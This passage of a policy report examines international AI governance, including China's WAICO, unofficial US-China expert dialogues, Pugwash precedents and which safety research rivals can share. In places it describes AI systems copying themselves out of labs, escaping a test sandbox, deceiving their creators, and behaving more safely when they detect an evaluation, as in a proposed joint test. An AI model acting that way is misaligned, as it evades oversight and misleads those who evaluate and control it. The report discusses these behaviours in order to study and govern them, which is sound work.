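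Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 is much more critical. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that WAICO could make China's approach to AI seem normal even without replacing other institutions. Officials who train together and use the same standards may then support those standards at the UN. China favours "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may control its own part of the internet, which Caster fears leaves people without protection from their governments.

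Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, doubts that WAICO's influence will come mainly from making rules. To her, it seems mostly a grouping of projects China was already running with individual countries. She expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. For instance, a hospital that builds its software around a Chinese model may keep that model's safety settings because changing them would be expensive.

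This would happen to some extent without WAICO, since Chinese open-weight models are cheap and already popular. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought China had helped more through its models than through diplomatic promises. They described WAICO as closer to a public relations exercise and noted that it had few high-level signatories.

Both views of WAICO can be right, because a government may gain a seat and still have little choice about the technology. The voting rules would allow Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa to build a majority against a Chinese proposal. Whether they could in practice will depend on who drafts the proposals, who pays the Secretariat and whether members can get help with non-Chinese models. If WAICO's matching service regularly recommended Indian, French or American suppliers when they offered a better product, the charge that it is a sales channel for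 China would be much weaker. The first programmes WAICO funds should be better evidence than its founding speeches.

### Does WAICO have a safety function?

One of the agreement's four purposes is to address AI risks jointly and promote safe and trustworthy AI, and another article lets the organisation coordinate governance rules and technical standards. But the functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models, inspecting data centres or licensing developers. The organisation is also limited to civilian AI, which excludes military systems and would make it awkward to monitor a data centre that served both businesses and the armed forces.

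An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed a much stronger organisation with the same name. It would have harmonised safety standards, monitored compliance and prevented the concentration of AI. The founding agreement adopted the idea of working on common standards but not the power to monitor compliance.

Blablová thinks WAICO could still make AI safer by encouraging stricter tests of Chinese models, some of which have weak safeguards. WAICO's members, who are also customers, could ask for a published test report before WAICO recommends a model, and the Council could vote to make this a condition of WAICO's matching service.

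Suppose a Kenyan bank wanted to use a Chinese model to answer customers. WAICO could require the supplier to show how often attackers could trick the model into revealing account details. If independent testers in Kenya and Malaysia repeated the test, the bank would not have to rely on the supplier's word. Such tests would mostly prevent ordinary harm. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would need more expertise and much tighter secrecy than a new organisation with 38 members is likely to have.

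China could show that it takes WAICO's safety purpose seriously by giving the organization testers, access to Chinese models and permission to publish unfavorable test results. Without these, WAICO will mainly work on development and sometimes discuss safety.

### Comparing the bodies

| Body | Who belongs | What it may decide | Technical skill | Extreme risks | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
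| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Its findings only | High, but no testing | Yes, among many subjects | UN members, but the US voted against its appointments |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing binding | Relies on the panel | Part of one theme | Both, the US at working level |
| International AI Safety Report | Advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | Its findings only | High, but no testing | Main subject | China; the US did not back the 2026 edition |
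| AI summits | Varies by host | Voluntary declarations | None of their own | Prominent in 2023, marginal in 2026 | Usually both |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten members, no leading emerging power | Shared test methods | Highest for testing | Yes | US only |
| BRICS | Most leading emerging powers | Joint positions by consensus | Little | Marginal | China only |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Joint positions by consensus | Little | Marginal in 2026 | Both |
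| OECD partnership | OECD states and others, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia | Guidance and definitions | High on policy and data | Some | US only |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary promises | Through the companies | Serious incidents and testing | Neither |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Council decisions, but no power to inspect | Not yet established | A stated purpose without specific powers | China only |

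The bodies that both powers attend have little technical expertise, and the most skilled testers have no Chinese colleagues. None of the ten bodies can require a developer to stop.

### Wide membership or demanding commitments

Part of the reason is that large groups find it harder to agree on demanding rules. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of accepting a strict rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is about 60% with ten states, 14% with 38, and 0.005% with 193. Real governments influence one another, so agreement may be easier once a few important states have accepted. Still, under consensus, negotiators have to satisfy every additional member, usually by weakening the text.

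Voting can remove that obstacle because a majority can adopt a strict rule, but a powerful state that loses the vote may leave the body or ignore the rule. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes how the IMF and the World Bank gave some members more votes than others, which keeps large contributors involved. Developing countries objected to that system in the 1960s and 1970s. An AI body with votes based on computing power would face a stronger form of the same objection, because by the UN panel's figures the United States and China would hold about 90% of the votes.

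Small groups do not always make strong commitments. The Paris Call has only six countries, yet it leaves companies to decide when testing is appropriate. A small group also needs members that host frontier developers. If ten governments that host none agreed on a strict training limit, it would restrain almost nothing.

Narrowing the subject is one way to ease the trade-off. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, examined 714 policy documents from four international organisations and recommends cooperating in specific domains without waiting for agreement on broad principles. A hundred states might accept a duty to name an office that receives AI warnings, even if they could never agree on who should control superintelligence.

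Members can also take on different duties. All members might report serious incidents, those with large data centres might declare their chips, and those with frontier developers might accept inspections. Brazil would have a seat and some obligations from the start, but inspectors would go first to where the most dangerous training could happen. The countries with the heaviest duties would probably demand more say over those duties, so the others would need some protection, such as a vote on when a rule ends.

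### Which body could do what

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected several overlapping institutions to share the work of governing AI. This now looks more realistic than a single world body. The table lists the organisations best placed to take on each of the main tasks.

| Task | Best placed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the evidence | Safety Report for detail, UN panel for reach | American support |
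| Develop tests | Network of testing institutes, with the ITU for published standards | India, Brazil and a link to Chinese testers |
| Define and collect incidents | OECD for definitions, UN for worldwide reports | Agreement on what companies must disclose |
| Train officials and widen access | UN and WAICO | Free choice of supplier |
| Give political support | G20 | American opposition to new rules and bodies |
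| Limit or inspect frontier training | None at present | Consent of the United States and China |

These bodies could most easily work together on incident reporting. The OECD could supply the definition, India could report under it because it already collects reports of cyber incidents, and the UN could pass on a summary to countries outside the OECD partnership. Urgent warnings between Washington and Beijing would still go through their own channel, because a general UN mailing list would be too slow and both governments would hesitate to describe an unfixed weakness to 191 others.

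Tests could spread in a similar way. The network could invite India to its next joint exercise and publish the less sensitive methods for anyone to use. WAICO could then ask suppliers to apply these methods to models that its members buy. A user in Nairobi would not need to care that the test came from London and the model from Beijing, so long as someone independent had checked the result. But China might dislike using a Western test in its own organisation, so it would help if Chinese testers compared the methods first.

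These bodies could do little to limit training until the United States and China made a new arrangement. The UN could then offer other states a way to join, and the G20 could help persuade those with large data centres to do so. Starting at the UN would include more countries from the beginning, but participants in the Brookings discussion expected little from its General Assembly unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem. They suggested that the two work on how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Such incidents would also concern every WAICO member that uses these models.

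## What can scientists, companies and research groups do, and at what risk?

Governments that are not ready to negotiate can still let their experts talk. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology takes part in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says participants can explore policy ideas while their governments keep "total deniability".

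Experts outside government can work out the details of a proposal without committing their governments to it. Suppose an American expert proposes that the United States and China report any AI agent that copies itself out of a laboratory. A Chinese colleague objects that a full report would reveal how the company's model works, so they limit the report to the time, the place and what the agent is doing. If an official had made the same suggestion, the other side might have treated it as an opening bid. Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials also lack the time to hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question.

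Experts can also build a shared vocabulary. In August 2024 Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, and they updated it in January 2026. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told the state newspaper China Daily that comparing definitions helped the two sides see where their ideas of risk differ. Such comparisons are useful for ambiguous words like *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

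Unofficial contact can continue when official talks stop. The American and Chinese governments held no AI dialogue between May 2024 and September 2026, but Brookings and Tsinghua kept meeting. Private foundations pay for their dialogue, so a new American president cannot end it by cutting a budget. The dialogue is less independent on the Chinese side, where scholars need at least their government's tolerance.

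These advantages did not keep the Geneva talks of May 2024 from going badly. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the talks "shambolic", and the Carnegie Endowment says the two sides arrived expecting different conversations. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had by then run for more than four years, so either nobody in it foresaw the mismatch or any warnings did not reach the meeting's planners.

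### Who runs the dialogues

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, describes much of this network. The table combines its account with records from funders and organisers.

| Forum | Organisers | Known funders | Meetings | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | 12 rounds since October 2019 | Glossary |
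| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Safe AI Forum, with local hosts | Open Philanthropy, Packard Foundation | Five since October 2023 | Joint statements, including red lines |
| Dialogue on the Digital Economy | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund | Not stated | Eight by October 2025 | Written consensus |

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue focuses on national security and has involved nearly 40 experts. They meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), so neither side has to face the political consequences of hosting the other.

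IDAIS is more technical and brings together senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they named five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, they asked states to support research on verification and to prepare for emergencies (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains a related proposal in which developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and countries could refuse market access to those that failed.

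The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, also holds smaller meetings. On 10 March 2026 its researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI and to discuss international coordination. China Focus reports no joint text from the meeting, so the meeting's value depends on how the participants used what they learned.

All this costs little. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* lists two grants from Open Philanthropy that total $1,167,513, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026. The five biggest American investors in AI were expected to spend roughly the sum of these grants every 73 seconds in 2026.

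Concordia AI, cited here mainly as a source on Chinese policy, also connects the two research communities. Brian Tse, a former affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, founded it as a social enterprise registered in Beijing. It has written papers with the Carnegie Endowment on AI safety as a global public good and on international scientific assessments. It hosted the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025, and was the conference's official adviser on AI governance in 2025. It needs the goodwill of Chinese authorities to keep such a role, and this may limit how bluntly it can criticise them.

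Other contacts are closer to government or less formal. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports on an August 2026 meeting in Beijing between Chinese officials, Chinese think tanks and Americans from groups including the Asia Society. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe a private trip they took to China in April 2026 to make the American case on loss of control and hear how Chinese experts saw it.

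These groups mainly connect China with the West, but there is also work with other emerging powers. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD took part in a session on coordinating AI safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, wanted to update an international statement of research priorities within a year. Five months later Singapore published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program trains African researchers in AI safety and governance. Carnegie India holds an annual technology summit with India's foreign ministry.

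India and Brazil need deniable talks with the West, on the Brookings–Tsinghua model, less than China does, because their officials can meet Western officials openly. Their researchers would gain more from funding, computing power and a role in designing tests.

### Did Pugwash change policy?

The best-documented precedent for these dialogues is Pugwash, a series of conferences named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from ten countries first met in July 1957. Three came from the Soviet Union and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, from China. The scientists attended as individuals, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

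In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could help check a ban on nuclear tests. The idea reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, within months, and in December he offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal, so it needed neither the detectors nor inspectors.

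Pugwash probably had more influence on missile defence. Many Soviet officials thought defending cities was obviously good, but American scientists argued that it was dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this argument at a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it at a summit in 1967, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

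The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied Soviet archives and interviewed participants for a 1999 book, credits contacts between scientists with helping to change Soviet thinking. But Soviet leaders also had reason to fear a costly race in a technology where the United States might pull ahead, and their own defences around Moscow were weak. The dialogue gave them an argument for restraint that they could adopt when it suited their interests.

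In 1986, scientists demonstrated a way to monitor nuclear tests before their governments had agreed to use it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. Two years later, the American and Soviet governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them agree on how to check limits on testing.

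Much of this influence depended on individuals with access to leaders. Jerome Wiesner attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960, shortly before he became Kennedy's science adviser. Yevgeny Velikhov, who helped arrange the 1986 project, advised Mikhail Gorbachev. China Focus cites Jade Leung as a recent parallel. She worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

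The comparison with AI has limits. By the time of Pugwash, governments controlled the weapons and had a fairly good idea of what they could do, whereas private companies build frontier models and people disagree about the danger. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings event in October 2026 that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because perceptions of risk differ too much and negotiators lack the necessary data, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He considers shared standards and guidelines more realistic.

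### Has any AI proposal reached an official text?

Participants in unofficial dialogues claim some influence. A speaker quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said that without these dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi, because the subject was complicated enough to need preparation. This is plausible, but ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier and Britain had just held the Bletchley summit, so the leaders had other reasons to discuss AI.

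The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals with AI in national security, so it may also have contributed to the 2024 commitment to keep people in control of nuclear launches. However, the United States had already adopted a similar policy for its own weapons in 2022, so the idea did not have to come from unofficial talks. The talks may still have helped Chinese officials accept it.

The scientists' statement on red lines, however, cannot have prompted the warning about deceptive and self-copying models from China's standards committee. The committee issued its warning at the end of February 2024, and the scientists met in Beijing the following month. The two groups may have shared sources, or their members may have talked earlier.

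The incident channel has the most suggestive history. On 12 May 2026, Xiao Qian proposed mechanisms for communicating about AI incidents, according to Concordia AI. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, and she and Edelman discussed its work at a United Nations conference that summer. The American proposal followed in September, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

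The order of events fits the claim that unofficial dialogue produced the channel, but no public evidence shows that Xiao's proposal reached the American officials who proposed the channel. The United States has used hotlines since 1963, so its officials could have thought of one themselves. Establishing the connection would require drafts, briefing notes or testimony from the officials involved. Historians of Pugwash got such evidence only decades later, so its absence now does not show that the dialogues had no effect.

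China Focus also identifies a clear failure in that no mechanism passes the glossary's definitions to the American standards agency, NIST, although the essay describes them as more precise than the government's own. It proposes that NIST and its Chinese counterpart, TC260, each appoint someone to follow the dialogues. This experiment would require little effort. If neither body adopted a single definition within two years, the case that the glossary can influence policy would be much weaker.

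### Which research can rivals share?

Experts who want to do more than talk have to choose projects that would not help a rival too much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose. It first cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides were safer if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

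American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Companies have cooperated too, with mixed results for the United States. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there invented residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical. This helped developers everywhere, but the laboratory also trained people who later strengthened China's AI industry.

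Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating on safety research:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader, through the results or through access to people and equipment.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

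They then consider four areas of research. Verification here covers any claim about an AI system, whether or not an agreement depends on it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard form for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared software and computers for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table summarizes their discussion.

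| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Low if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, such as chip designs or data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very low, since they record known methods | Minimal | Low if they avoid sensitive subjects | Little directly, but states may tilt standards in their own favour |
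| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools also help developers | Limited, because partners can see how others use a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or back doors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase better scores | Serious if partners share ways to draw out a model's full ability | Serious for hacking or weapons tests | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

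Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas within each pair, and they do not advise rivals to avoid the harder two. Their ranking is a judgement based on technical argument, and it does not account for the benefits of cooperation, so a riskier project could still be the better choice.

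The differences in risk within each area are at least as important as those between areas. Under verification, a method for marking AI-generated pictures reveals almost nothing, but designing a tamper-proof chip together could require each side to explain its best hardware. Under protocols, companies could agree on how to protect model weights without describing their own defences. Similarly, governments have long developed encryption standards together and then built them into separate systems.

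### A joint test for models that recognise tests

In the China Daily article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that American and Chinese experts exchange ideas on models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Evaluations are one of the harder areas, but researchers could design such a project to avoid most of the four risks.

Suppose researchers at Tsinghua and an American university write 100 office tasks in two versions, one whose file names and instructions make it obvious that the task is a test, and one that looks like ordinary work. They give both sets to Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and count how often the model deletes files it was told to keep. If it does so in 2 of the obvious tests and 12 of the realistic ones, standard safety tests probably make it look safer than it is.

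Measuring this gap would do little to make AI more capable. The main danger is that developers might train on the published tasks, and later models could then pass without being any safer. Each university could keep half of its tasks private and publish only the scores for that half.

The project would also do little to help China catch up, provided the researchers used published methods. They would have to leave out new techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, because a developer could use them to improve a product. Testing models on office tasks, rather than on attacking a power grid, would avoid the risk of revealing national secrets.

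Code from one university could still contain a back door. Each team could run the tests on computers disconnected from its other systems. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest developing shared tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. They propose this for verification, but it would work here too.

Sheehan also asks how to build sandboxes (closed environments for testing models) that can contain the models being tested. Cooperation on this would be harder. Every developer would benefit from knowing which weakness the OpenAI system used to escape in 2026, but so would anyone planning to break into a laboratory. The two universities could share general designs and test them on small models. The details of a real escape would be better sent privately to the companies that needed to fix the same fault.

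### Objections to talking

Some critics object that dialogue lends credibility to a rival's government. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee accused the Pugwash conferences of serving Soviet propaganda. Similar doubts apply to China, where the network that represents the country's safety institutes abroad includes two bodies with direct government ties. China Focus acknowledges that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the state's position. It asks Chinese institutions to publish their methods and let outsiders review how they are run.

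A joint statement is also safer if it contains only technical claims that others can test. If a Chinese and an American laboratory report that a model copied itself in 3 of 50 trials, a sceptic can repeat the trials. Nobody can check the laboratories' praise for each other's "responsible approach", and either government can use it for publicity.

Talks can also become a substitute for action. A government may point to its experts' friendly meetings while its companies race ahead. Hass says that progress over seven years of dialogue has been jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. If so, a useless dialogue is hard to recognise. Organisers could promise a specific product by a set date, such as a tested reporting form within 12 months, and funders could stop paying if the organisers missed several deadlines.

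Safety talks could also turn into bargaining over technology. The Carnegie Endowment, which favours dialogue, says Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Unofficial participants cannot make such a deal, but they can argue for one when they get home. This is legitimate, provided they disclose who pays them and whether they work for a company that would gain.

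The intelligence objection is harder to answer. Experts may give away secrets without noticing, and some participants may be there to collect them. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials reply that Washington also learns about China's progress and weaknesses from talks. China Focus likewise urges Congress to treat unofficial dialogue as "intelligence, not concession". This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese security officials, who can read it too, a reason to treat visiting Americans as spies.

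A better safeguard is to decide in advance what not to discuss. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a guide to subjects that experts can discuss without leaking sensitive information, such as lessons from each country's AI regulation. Universities already tell researchers to check partners against sanctions lists and to look up export controls. Bucknall and colleagues find these general rules too broad, because they do not address how a particular piece of AI research could help a rival. Researchers could use Bucknall and colleagues' four risks as a checklist before each project.

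The dialogues may also reach mostly people who already agree with them. Foundations that care about AI safety fund much of the work, while the think tanks with the most influence in Washington, according to China Focus, concentrate on security and competition and move in different circles. Inviting a few people who favour strict controls on China would make a dialogue less comfortable, but officials would take its conclusions more seriously. Such people may not want to come. A person quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* said it had become increasingly difficult to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI.

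### The case for country specialists

Dialogues need people who understand the other country, and 80,000 Hours argues that the West has too few of them. In 2013 American colleges and universities had 197,757 students of French and 61,055 students of Chinese. An English speaker needs about six months of full-time study to learn French and about 18 months to learn Chinese. Few Americans now study in China, and 80,000 Hours estimates that about a fifth of those who do are on one programme, the Schwarzman Scholarship at Tsinghua.

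The enrolment figures are old, and AI translation has since made it much easier to read a Chinese regulation. It has helped less with judging which officials matter or how a proposal will sound to people in Beijing. 80,000 Hours emphasizes this kind of knowledge more than language alone. It recommends at least a year in China, a strong local network, and a second skill such as policy work or technical research.

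80,000 Hours puts China first in its advice partly because knowledge of the country would be useful for several dangers. China is a nuclear power, a leader in biotechnology and home to nearly a fifth of the world's people, so a specialist who started with AI could move to pandemics or nuclear risk. But 80,000 Hours also considers other emerging powers under-explored, and suggests that people early in their careers ask which countries will matter most in a few decades. Brazil or the Gulf may be a better choice for someone who already speaks Portuguese or Arabic.

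80,000 Hours acknowledges that it knows only a few people who have tried to build this kind of expertise, so it is not sure what success looks like. It also does not know how useful learning Hindi, Russian, Arabic or Portuguese would be. Chinese think tanks rarely hire foreigners, so working at one is seldom an option. 80,000 Hours also warns that well-meaning outsiders can do harm, for example by translating material badly or by promoting their ideas in China in a way that backfires.

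Specialists can face serious career risks. Time in China, and possibly even a visit, could rule a person out of some government jobs in the United States and elsewhere. Conversely, a job at a think tank known for hostility to China can make it harder to work with Chinese organisations later. A 22-year-old may therefore have to choose between advising a government on China and spending time there.

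This is a serious problem for the approach, because the dialogues that most clearly influenced policy did so through people like Wiesner, who went on to work for a president. If experience in China keeps people out of government, more specialists will produce more good papers, but those papers will be no more likely to influence decisions. Governments could reduce the problem by telling applicants in advance which kinds of study and contact are acceptable. Until they do, the diplomatic service is one of the safer routes. Hass worked at the American embassy in Beijing before he joined the White House staff and, later, the dialogue with Tsinghua. But embassies have few jobs, and these are open only to a country's own citizens.
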